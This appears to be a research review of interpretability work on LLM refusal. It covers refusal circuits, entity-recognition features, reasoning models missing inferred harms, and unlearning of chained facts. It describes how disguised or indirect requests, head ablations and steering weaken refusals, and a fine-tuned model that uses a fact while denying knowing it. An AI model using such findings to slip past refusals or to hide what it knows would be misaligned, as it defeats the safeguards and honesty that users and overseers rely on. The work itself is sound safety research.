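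In the restoration experiments with three tokens patched, refusals fell from 84 per cent at layer 16 to 17 per cent at layer 22, but the model gave no correct answers at either layer. This suggests that a model that recognises a forbidden subject only in its later layers may do so too late to refuse properly but early enough to disrupt the answer. An indirect request might then get a wrong or garbled reply, which an experimenter could mistake for a failure to chain the facts.

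Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found some evidence that one attention head at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B helps start a refusal, which later heads then strengthen. Removing this "gate" weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. The gate does not control refusal by itself, though. Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests after Frank ablated its gate alone, but refused only eight of 33 after he ablated ten heads across several layers.

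Frank also disguised requests so that a model would have to work out what they said. With these requests, the gate's activation had 70 per cent less effect on the internal refusal signal in Qwen3-8B, and about 99 per cent less in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. In Phi-4-mini, signs of sensitive content appeared in layers after the gate. A model could similarly fail to refuse an indirect prompt if it inferred the subject too late for the gate to respond. But the models mostly treated the disguised requests as puzzles, and Frank leaves open whether they understood them.

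Xu and colleagues offer a different reason why a model might understand a forbidden meaning and still not refuse. One rewording of their prompts changed the meaning and so weakened the refusal signal. An addition then restored the meaning in another way, but recovered only 63 per cent of the lost signal. In the 13 cases they selected for closer study, the model's replies expressed the original claim without a refusal. Refusal therefore depended partly on how the prompt expressed the claim. This gives the association hypothesis some support, although the claim was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall it.

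Neither two-choice study shows how refusal training affects a model's recall of a chained fact. Liu and colleagues produced most of their refusals through instructions, and in both studies the prompt contained the correct answer. A closer test would put the Dallas question, without any options, to a model trained to refuse the Texas question. If the model answered "Austin" while its refusal features stayed inactive, researchers could activate those features and see whether the answer disappeared. If the model answered while the features were active, researchers would need an explanation other than the question failing to trigger them.

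## Traced prompts in which refusal depends on an inference

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach alone or ammonia alone, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The request doesn't mention any danger, so the model has to supply that fact itself. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal with the method they used for the Dallas question. Two of their other cases are also relevant to whether refusal depends on what a model recalls or infers.

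### Tracing a refusal backwards

s another. Researchers start from a single output token and follow the arrows back to the words of the prompt. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues started from that token. They dropped the features that had little effect on it and grouped the rest by hand.

The graph describes a substitute model that reproduces Haiku's activity imperfectly. Error nodes represent the activity that the substitute's features don't explain, so a path that leads back to an error node ends without an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. A case can therefore show that Haiku uses a mechanism, but not that it usually does. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) have since released *circuit-tracer*,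 a software library for finding such graphs, which should make it easier to look for the same mechanisms in other models.

### Two cleaning products

In the graph for the advertisement, the words "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing these chemicals. The danger features activate others that respond to harmful requests from a user. These activate features for refusing, which make the response more likely to open with "I". Features that detect a conversation between a user and an assistant also contribute.

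Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, leaving the prompt unchanged.

| Features suppressed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Conversation between user and assistant | An immediate warning |

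The first result matters most for the association hypothesis, because the model complied without the inferred danger even though the prompt still contained both chemicals. The late warning fits this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the danger features only in the prompt, so those features could become active again once the model had written "bleach" and "ammonia" in its reply.

In the second result, suppressing the harmful-request features stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still represented the danger and wrote about it. The explanation for the third result is that the graph also contains features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features normally suppress. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favoured the standard apology so strongly that it suppressed a warning that would have been just as appropriate.

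For at least one prompt, therefore, refusal does not depend only on the form of the request. However, the inference is short. The prompt names both chemicals, and safety advice often mentions them together, so the model may have learned the pair as a unit. The Dallas question, by contrast, never names Texas, so the model has to infer it. Lindsey and colleagues also report only the effect of removing the danger features. Adding those features to a request about bleach alone would show whether they are enough to cause a refusal.

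The case also differs from refused knowledge because Haiku uses the fact that the mixture is dangerous as a reason to withhold an advertisement, but does not withhold the fact itself. In a model trained to keep the capital of Texas secret, retrieving the answer would have to trigger the refusal to state it.

### A missing concept and an ignored one

In the second case, the model did not piece together a harmful subject internally until it had written the subject out, and it refused only after giving part of an answer. Someone who saw only the reply might think that the model had understood the subject all along but had not refused at first.

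The graph and a steering experiment suggest that the concept of the complete harmful request was missing. Even after writing the subject, the model represented it without connecting it to what the user wanted done. Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for the complete request at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This made the harmful-request features active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject alone never raised the probability of refusal above 6 per cent. The path from concept to refusal evidently worked, although showing this took an unusually strong signal.

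Suppose a model trained to refuse the Texas question answers the Dallas question with "Austin". If it took the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, its Texas features may have stayed inactive, leaving nothing to trigger a refusal. If it represented the capital of Texas as a single concept and still answered, that concept failed to trigger a refusal. An intermediate possibility, closer to what happened in Haiku, is that "Texas" and "capital" were both active but the model had not combined them into the request it learned to refuse.

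Activating a feature for "the capital of Texas" would distinguish these explanations. This should restore the refusal if the concept was missing or incomplete, and change little if the concept doesn't affect refusal. In the first case, the model needs to complete the inference before it answers. In the second, it needs training that connects the concept to refusal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a related prompt that Haiku refused even though the graph contained no features specific to the harmful action. When the researchers put a harmless request in the same unusual format, Haiku refused that too and wrongly described it as a request for something dangerous. It answered the same request when they worded it normally. The graph led back mostly to error nodes, so it does not identify the cause. The researchers speculate that the format resembled prompts the model had learned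 to refuse. If so, some of Haiku's refusals depend on an inference and others on surface cues, and finding examples of one kind is little evidence of how common the other is.

### Declining as the default

In the third case, a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a question it can't answer because Lindsey and colleagues made up the name. Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him.

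In the graph, features that are active in almost any conversation with a user feed into a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this tendency. When the prompt names "Michael Jordan" instead of "Michael Batkin", features for known people and known answers inhibit both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

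Steering mostly supported this account. In the Batkin prompt, activating the known-answer features at five times their baseline strength reduced the probability that the reply began with "I" from 99.7 per cent to 9 per cent, and the most likely reply became "Chess". In the Jordan prompt, activating the "can't answer" features at 20 times their baseline strength made "I" the most likely opening, at 54 per cent. But activating the unfamiliar-name features just as strongly left "Basketball" at 99 per cent, which the graph did not predict. Lindsey and colleagues conclude from this failure and the large interventions they needed that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

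Refusal here depends on recall, or at least on recognising a name, and a model can recognise a name without recalling the relevant fact. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he had not written. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model did not have the fact it needed. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined.

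If familiarity with a name is enough to turn off the default, an indirect request that names Dallas could turn it off whether or not the model can recall anything about the capital of Texas. This is because the mechanism responds to the subject of a question, which an indirect request changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Similar features exist in Google's Gemma 2 models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature at the last token of the name, they calculated

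separation = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A high score marks a known-entity feature, and a strongly negative one marks an unknown-entity feature. To find features that work for all four types, each feature was judged by the type on which it separated known from unknown entities least well. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features that best separated the two appeared from around layer 9. One responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

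Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then tested them in the chat model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Activating the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, whatever the type of entity. With that feature active, the model even declined to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. Deleting the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, while activating the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly.

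These interventions were very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector it changed. However, random features at the same strength served as a control. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

When Ferrando and colleagues activated the unknown-entity feature at a known name, the later attention heads that normally extract attributes attended less to that name. The feature can therefore interfere with recall as well as promote a refusal. Goel and colleagues similarly found that signs of harm can steer attention away from a correct answer.

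### Models that answer by default

Not all models share Haiku's default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 were about something after the model's training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind named a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. In this model, a recent date seems to prompt refusal more reliably than a failure to recall the answer does.

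Fine-tuning may explain why the models differ. Llama 3's developers describe a training stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. When Qwen3-1.7B was steered away from refusal, most of its refusals became wrong answers, but its correct answers to other questions stayed correct. The refusal direction apparently controls how the reply opens but not what the model can recall.

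Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the order of events in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it replied as

margin = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention)

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin between answering and abstaining can be divided among attention heads and MLPs. Components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. The later components were often too weak to reverse the preference, so the margin still favoured an answer for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average. Amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold barely reduced these errors, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

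Many of these questions were unanswerable because a passage lacked the necessary information, so they don't test whether a model recognises a name. But the results suggest that we can't assume open models of this size work like Haiku, which declines unless it recognises the name. Researchers need to establish what their model does by default before they interpret a refusal as a response to a withheld fact.

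### How specific harms could become general refusals

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how strongly features affect one another across many texts, not just on individual prompts. They found that features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, feed into a general harmful-request feature. The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text like that in pretraining data. The general feature responds to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant, and it feeds into refusal features deeper in the model.

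This led to the hypothesis that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusal. Lindsey and colleagues add that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because a dictionary trained on few refusals may lack features for them even if the model represents them.

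Other evidence fits the hypothesis better. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* found that harm features help to activate refusal features in two open chat models. Llorente-Saguer could separate harmful from harmless requests in base models, while Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor of the refusal direction before fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues used entity features from a base model to control refusals in a chat model, which is another example of fine-tuning using features the base model already had. None of these studies followed a particular connection from a harm feature to a refusal feature through training, which would test the hypothesis directly.

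*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a way to find such connections in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers measured refusal by how far the vector x₁₅, at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt, points along the refusal direction r. They then asked which small changes to the vectors x₅, at layer 5, would increase that measure fastest. The gradient g gives the answer:

g = ∂(x₁₅ · r) / ∂x₅

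A feature with direction d gets the score g · d, summed over the tokens of the prompt. A high score means that adding the feature at layer 5 should strengthen the refusal signal at layer 15.

They tried this on three harmless prompts that the model answered, about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to pay for a service. For the payment prompt, high-scoring features included ones for scams and concealment. Adding the scam feature made the model refuse to help with a scam, although the prompt hadn't mentioned one. For the laboratory prompt, adding a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse, citing a potentially dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction itself also made the model refuse, but it gave less specific reasons.

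The wiring hypothesis predicts these topical refusals, because it holds that different concepts lead to refusal by a shared route. The refusals also show that a concept can cause a refusal without appearing in the request. But the researchers inserted the concepts into the model, so the experiment does not show that the model would infer them. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and made all three prompts borderline, so a small intervention might be enough to cause a refusal. The wording of a refusal is uncertain evidence of its cause, since a model may begin to refuse and then generate a reason that suits the context.

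If the hypothesis is right, refusals of dangerous requests should extend to some indirect ones, because a harm that the model infers can activate the same features as a harm that the user states. This is less likely for the capital of Texas, because pretraining gives the model no reason to treat it as harmful and refusal training has to build the connection from a few examples. The Dallas question should trigger refusal if training connects refusal to the internal concept of Texas together with "capital", but it should be answered if training connects refusal to features of the particular words.

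### When a model writes out its reasoning

A model that has to answer immediately may infer "Texas" only in its middle layers, too late to trigger a refusal. If it first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" passes through every layer at its own position, and all later positions can attend to it. Written reasoning could therefore give the model another opportunity to refuse before it starts its answer.

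Fu, Shahgir and colleagues provide the broadest evidence in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). They compared harmful requests stated outright with the same requests left for the model to infer from the prompt. In one condition, the inference required a bridge concept that the prompt never named. They counted a reply as safe unless an automated judge found that it fully met the harmful request, so a partial answer could count as safe.

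With short prompts, 15 models gave safe replies to an average of 100 per cent of the requests that were stated outright, but only 52 per cent of those that required them to infer an unstated bridge concept. With 64,000 tokens of text in the prompt, the figures were 95 and 40 per cent. Inability to make the inference doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B inferred correctly in every harmless version of the bridge requests, at every length tested.

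Raising the reasoning effort of the larger GPT-OSS-120B from low to high increased the share of safe replies to inferred requests from 72 to 92 per cent with short prompts and from 12 to 63 per cent with the longest ones. Fu and colleagues also classified the failures in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning on prompts of 16,000 tokens.

| Reasoning effort | Average length in characters | Safe replies | Did not recognise the harm | Warned but complied |
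|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising harm more often. When it failed to recognise harm, it had still pieced the request together, so completing an inference does not guarantee a refusal. In the cases in the last column, the model gave some sign of recognising the problem but complied anyway, which is closer to a concept having no effect on refusal.

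These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing the bridge entity. Higher effort also gives the model more time to check its answer or recall a safety policy, and Fu and colleagues did not vary whether the reasoning named the missing concept while holding everything else fixed. A researcher could test this on the Dallas question by starting the reasoning with "Dallas is in Texas" in some runs and with an equally long sentence about Dallas that doesn't name the state in others. More refusals after the first sentence would show that naming Texas matters.

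Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, manipulated the text of the reasoning, but used requests whose wording was itself harmful or borderline. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had four open models write up to five pieces of reasoning, then generated five final replies from each. They scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1 and compared how much the scores varied.

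If one piece of reasoning always leads to refusal (a score of 0), another always leads to full compliance (a score of 1), and the two occur equally often, the prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Among responses that follow the same reasoning, the standard deviation is 0, so the choice of reasoning accounts for all of the variation. In all four models, fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

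Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts on which the reasoning made the most difference and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence to find where the outcome was settled. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became more certain gradually. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. Two opening sentences that described the same harmful request in almost the same words led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. Both named the subject, so this model can name a forbidden subject and still not refuse.

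A refusal signal during the reasoning may not last, either. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used a probe to track this signal through the prompt and reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the final reply. In better-aligned models, it barely fell and sometimes rose. A model could therefore show an internal sign of refusal while writing that Dallas is in Texas, and then still answer "Austin".

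## Training on direct questions and testing indirect ones

Researchers could test the association hypothesis directly by training a model to refuse to state certain facts, then asking it questions that depend on those facts while tracing both the facts and the refusal through its layers. No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest evidence comes from studies that test refusal training on reworded requests and studies that test unlearning on chains of facts.

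### Refusals trained on questions about famous people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of making Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini forget 200 famous people. One method, called rejection tuning, is a simple form of refusal training. The model writes questions about a person, and the researchers fine-tune it to respond to them with "I do not know the answer".

They tested each model on new questions about the person and on sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a detail left blank. They also tested it on related subjects that it should still discuss. If the target is the novelist Stephen King, the model should no longer name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The table gives average results for Llama over 100 people. The score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply.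 Gradient ascent, shown for comparison, is an unlearning method that trains the model to assign a lower probability to text about the person.

| Prompt | Before training | After refusal training | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the person | 76.4 | 13.4 | 31.6 |
| Blanks about the person | 85.9 | 72.7 | 39.1 |
| Questions about neighbouring subjects | 85.3 | 45.6 | 73.6 |
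| Blanks about neighbouring subjects | 95.6 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

After refusal training, the score for questions about neighbouring subjects fell by 47 per cent, while the score for fill-in-the-blank prompts about the target person fell by 15 per cent. The drop therefore depended more on whether the prompt was a question than on whether it was about the target. With gradient ascent, the subject mattered more. Both scores for the target fell by more than half, and both scores for the neighbours fell by less than 15 per cent.

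Refusal training also left the model about as familiar with the person as before. Jin and colleagues measured how improbable passages about the person were under the model, so a higher score means less familiarity. The score was 226.7 for the original model, 222.7 after refusal training, and 258.6 after gradient ascent was used instead.

These results support the claim that refusal depends on the form of the request, at least for one model and one training recipe. The same recipe hardly affected Phi-3 Mini, whose score on direct questions fell from 47.4 to 46.6. Jin and colleagues report that refusal training had no significant effect on neighbouring subjects when they trained Llama on 10 to 50 people at once, so the spread to neighbours may depend on the training set. A fill-in-the-blank prompt is also still a fairly direct request. The sentence is usually about the person, and the blank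 is the detail being sought, so the model doesn't have to infer one fact from another.

### Which new prompts a refusal reaches

A trained refusal should spread most easily among prompts that the model represents in similar ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it had been answering wrongly. For one kind of wrong answer, the model's internal states formed a distinct cluster, and after training on 1,000 examples it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. For another kind, the internal states varied from subject to subject, and the model refused only 33 per cent.

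If this holds for withheld facts, a model trained to refuse to name any of the 50 state capitals could learn a common pattern, such as a request for a capital, and might recognise it in the Dallas question. A model trained to refuse to name only the capital of Texas would have to learn something more specific, and its refusal might extend to fewer indirect questions.

Sometimes the model learns a very narrow cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, and the other half omitted this instruction. When the researchers removed it from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

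The position of a faulty step in a chain also affects how often models correctly decline a question. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, which could search Wikipedia, on 889 questions that a model should decline because one step has no known answer, rests on a false premise or lacks necessary context. All ten did best when the faulty step came last. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason in 42.9 per cent of cases overall, with 55.4 per cent when the faulty step came last, 31.2 per cent when it came in the middle and 29.6 per cent when it came first.

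False premises were the easiest fault for models to spot, but they don't explain the gap between questions with a fault at the end and those with one in the middle, because they account for 59 per cent of each group. Xie and colleagues suggest that a plausible later step draws attention away from the fault. Asking for the river that flows through the capital of Texas might similarly lead a model to answer despite being trained to refuse. This is only an analogy, since these models declined because a question had no good answer, and nobody had trained them to withhold one.

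Training can produce a model that uses a fact and denies knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose answers assumed the user was of one particular gender, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. On two-choice questions that depended on gender, it did about as well as an ordinary model that was told the gender in its prompt. In selected examples, the logit lens showed words for the correct gender while the model was denying that it knew. Because the researchers trained the model both to use the fact and to deny knowing it, the experiment leaves open whether a model trained only to deny a fact it already used would keep using it.

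### A weight change that acts on some prompts

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how refusal training changes a model's weights. They trained a small transformer on artificial instructions, each of which combined an operation with material to apply it to. As with "capital" and "Texas", neither part alone determined whether the model should refuse. They trained the model to output a special refusal token for the forbidden combinations.

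They then compared one MLP matrix before and after this training. If W is the original matrix and ΔW is the change, the new matrix turns an input vector a into

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The first term is what the original model would have computed, and the second is what refusal training added. In the simplest case, the change has one input direction v, one output direction u and a strength σ, so that

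ΔWa = σ(v·a)u

Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 2. If a forbidden instruction has a v·a of 0.9, the training adds 1.8u. If another instruction has a v·a of 0.05, it adds only 0.1u, and the model behaves almost as it did before. For the strongest input directions of ΔW, Jain and colleagues found that the added term was much larger for forbidden instructions than for permitted ones, where it was close to zero. The output directions of ΔW also lay mostly outside the range of vectors that W could produce, so the forbidden instructions moved into a separate cluster.

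To test whether ΔW caused the refusals, they multiplied it by a factor α. Raising α from 0 to 1 separated the two clusters, and raising it further strengthened refusal without much effect on permitted instructions. The forbidden instructions that the model failed to refuse had activations close to those of permitted ones, and ΔW hardly affected them.

This makes the association hypothesis concrete. Refusal training might leave the recall of "Austin" intact and add a term that pushes the model towards refusing whenever its internal state has a large component along v. The model would then answer the Dallas question only if the inferred combination of "Texas" and "capital" had a small component along v when it reached the altered layers.

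Neither outcome follows from the experiment, because the artificial instructions involve no stored facts about the world and no chained recall. Using 500 natural-language instructions, Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a weight change in similar directions. They did most of the detailed analysis on the small model's last two layers, whereas the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B is strongest in the middle of the network.

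### Why unlearning is an imperfect substitute

Researchers have tested chained facts more often after unlearning than after refusal training. The two can look alike, and Jain and colleagues treat unlearning as one form of safety fine-tuning. For a prompt x, they write the quantities to minimise as

refusal training: ℓ(refusal | x)

unlearning: ℓ(refusal | x) − γ ℓ(answer | x)

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response and γ sets the weight of the second term. Some unlearning methods use only that second term. For the Texas question, it lowers the probability of "Austin" directly, which refusal training does not.

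Unlearning is a harder test of whether a fact survives than ordinary refusal training, because it trains against the answer itself. If a model can still use a fact in a chain of reasoning after unlearning, the fact would probably also have survived refusal training. But a model trained to refuse may recognise a forbidden subject wherever it appears, and so decline indirect requests that an unlearned model would answer.

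When a model fails a question that requires combining facts after unlearning, the cause is also unclear. The training may have removed the fact, or it may have damaged the model's ability to combine facts, which was already unreliable.

### The stored fact and the route to the output

Hase and colleagues had found that knowing where a model stores a fact does not help in changing it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether it helps depends on which part of the recall process the developer changes.

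They used the facts about athletes from the Google DeepMind experiment and trained newer models to forget who plays basketball while remembering who plays the other sports. If p is the probability of the correct sport, the loss for a fact to be forgotten is

−log(1 − p)

This is large when p is close to 1 and almost zero when p is close to 0, so training barely changes the model once it no longer gives the answer.

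Guo and colleagues confined the training to different sets of components. They chose one set by attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching that finds the components that most affect the output. Another set was the MLPs responsible for fact lookup. To find these, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. In the direct test, the model had to complete a sentence about an athlete's sport, and in the other it had to choose from four sports.

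| Components trained | Direct accuracy, basketball | Multiple-choice accuracy, basketball | Direct accuracy, other sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-linked, by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| Output-linked, by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 |

After training guided by attribution patching, the model never completed the sentence with "basketball" but still chose the right sport in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The stored fact must therefore be partly separate from the route to the output. Attention heads have to move "basketball" from the athlete's name to the last position to complete the sentence, but the model can answer a multiple-choice question just by matching the athlete with one of the options. Training can block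 one route without blocking the other. Both routes fail if the name never acquires the attribute "basketball".

Targeting fact lookup has a smaller advantage than the contrast between 0.767 and 0.110 suggests. Training the whole model, without first locating anything in it, lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 0.196, so most of the contrast comes from the output-linked method's poor result.

The figure of 0.110 is also lower than chance. A model that had lost the facts would guess among the four sports and score 0.25. Every forgotten athlete played basketball, so the model could have learned to avoid that option for any athlete.

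Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by training the models to assign a wrong sport to each of 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports, so avoiding a single option would not help. In multiple-choice questions, models with altered lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any others. Probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers of models with output-linked changes, with peak accuracy close to 100 per cent. They were least accurate on models with altered lookup layers, although in one of the three models accuracy was about as low after training the whole model.

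A multiple-choice question changes how the model delivers a fact, but the model still only has to recall the sport of a named athlete. A question with a second hop would also require the model to use the sport to look up another fact, such as how many players a team in that sport has on court. The model could fail at this even where it succeeds at multiple choice.

### Forgetting one link in a chain

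Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, trained models to forget 523 facts from MQuAKE, a collection of chained questions based on Wikidata. They then asked questions of two to four hops in which at least one link was a forgotten fact. One of their methods closely resembles refusal training. It uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer for each forgotten fact.

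This training alone ruined the models' recall of everything, so Choi and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning on facts the models should keep. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Ranked first" is the percentage of questions for which the correct answer was the model's top prediction, and "overlap" measures how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

| Questions | Ranked first, before | Ranked first, after | Overlap, before | Overlap, after |
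|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, forgotten fact | 99.2 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 36.3 |
| Chain with a forgotten fact | 98.1 | 90.3 | 29.2 | 24.0 |
| Direct, retained fact | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Chain of retained facts | 98.3 | 95.4 | 28.0 | 33.3 |

By the ranking measure, the training affected direct questions far more than chains. The overlap measure is harder to interpret because the extra fine-tuning improved the replies about retained facts. If scores for the forgotten facts had risen at the same rate, they would have been about 69.0 for direct questions and 34.7 for chains. The actual scores are 47 per cent lower than these figures for direct questions and 31 per cent lower for chains. The training therefore affected chains too, though less than direct questions.

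Phi-3.5 Mini's overlap, by contrast, fell from 52.6 to 6.7 on chains with a forgotten fact and from 53.8 to 9.8 on chains of retained facts. The model had stopped giving useful answers to chained questions of any kind. Yet the correct answer ranked first more often than before in both groups, so the rankings gave no sign that the model had lost the answers.

Larger sets of forgotten facts caused a similar problem in Llama. When Choi and colleagues increased the number from 104 to 1,046, the model did worse on chains with a forgotten fact, but also on chains of retained facts. They attribute the apparent improvement in unlearning to a general loss of knowledge.

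A correct answer to a chained question doesn't always depend on the forgotten fact. One question asked for the continent of the country that the rugby club Castres Olympique comes from. Before any unlearning, Llama placed this French club in the United Kingdom, yet still answered "Europe". There are few continents, so a model can get the last step right after getting the first one wrong. On the same question, an unlearned model wrote "France" before it wrote "Europe". The test therefore let models write out intermediate steps, and its results can't be read as a measure of latent multi-hop recall.

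### Six other ways to ask

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested whether the kind of reasoning matters. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, applies six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. It asks for the forgotten facts directly and through six structures of question. For each structure, it gives a forget-quality score:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

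A score of 0 means that unlearning had no effect, and a score of 1, reported as 100 in the benchmark, means that the model no longer gets any of the questions right. A negative score means that it gets more of them right than before unlearning.

The table adapts the six structures to the capital of Texas and gives two methods' scores on Llama. The task-vector method trains the model further on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

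| Structure | Example | Gradient ascent | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the capital of Texas? | 72.0 | 59.0 |
| Chain | Which river flows through the capital of Texas? | 82.8 | 63.5 |
| Rule applied to a case | Legislatures meet in state capitals. Where does that of Texas meet? | 76.7 | 52.7 |
| Another name | What is the capital of the Lone Star State? | 69.1 | 39.8 |
| Shared property | What do Austin and Sacramento have in common? | 74.7 | 69.4 |
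| Elimination | The capital of Texas isn't Dallas or Houston. Which city is it? | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| Negated consequence | The capital of Texas hosts its legislature. Houston doesn't. What follows? | 88.6 | 27.6 |

Before unlearning, Llama answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions in the Wikidata-based set correctly. Its score of 59.0 in the task-vector column means that it kept 41 per cent of that accuracy, so it would still answer 0.41 × 82.9 = 34.0 per cent correctly. Before unlearning, its accuracy on the six indirect structures averaged 65.8 per cent. If each structure had started from that average, accuracy would fall to 24.0 per cent on chains (a score of 63.5), but only to 47.6 per cent on questions with a negated consequence (a score of 27.6).

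The scores for chains show that indirect questions don't always leak more than direct ones. Unlearning suppressed chains more than direct questions in eight of the 18 combinations of model and method, and less in the other ten. In Llama, for example, gradient ascent suppressed chains more than direct questions (82.8 versus 72.0), and so did the task-vector method.

The low score for negated consequences may not show a leak. In one benchmark question, based on the Harry Potter books, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't, and the model has to say what follows. It can conclude that the person isn't Dumbledore's student without remembering anything about Dumbledore. When the prompt supplies the premises, a correct answer shows that the model can reason, and forgetting the underlying fact should make little difference. This would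 also help explain why some methods score below zero on this structure, as low as −43.9.

Elimination questions give somewhat better evidence. Gradient ascent, the task-vector method and a third method that trains against the original answers never suppressed answers to these questions more than answers to direct ones in any of the three models. An elimination question names wrong answers, which may help a model with a weakened memory of "Austin" pick it out. Naming them also makes guessing easier, so a correct answer still doesn't prove that the fact survived.

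### Forgetting or general damage

Unlearning might suppress chains strongly because it damages other things that a chain needs. Suppose a forgotten fact survives equally often in direct questions and in chains. After gradient ascent, Llama kept 28 per cent of its accuracy on direct questions and 17.2 per cent on chains. If everything else that a chain requires survives at a rate q, then

0.28 × q = 0.172, so q ≈ 0.61

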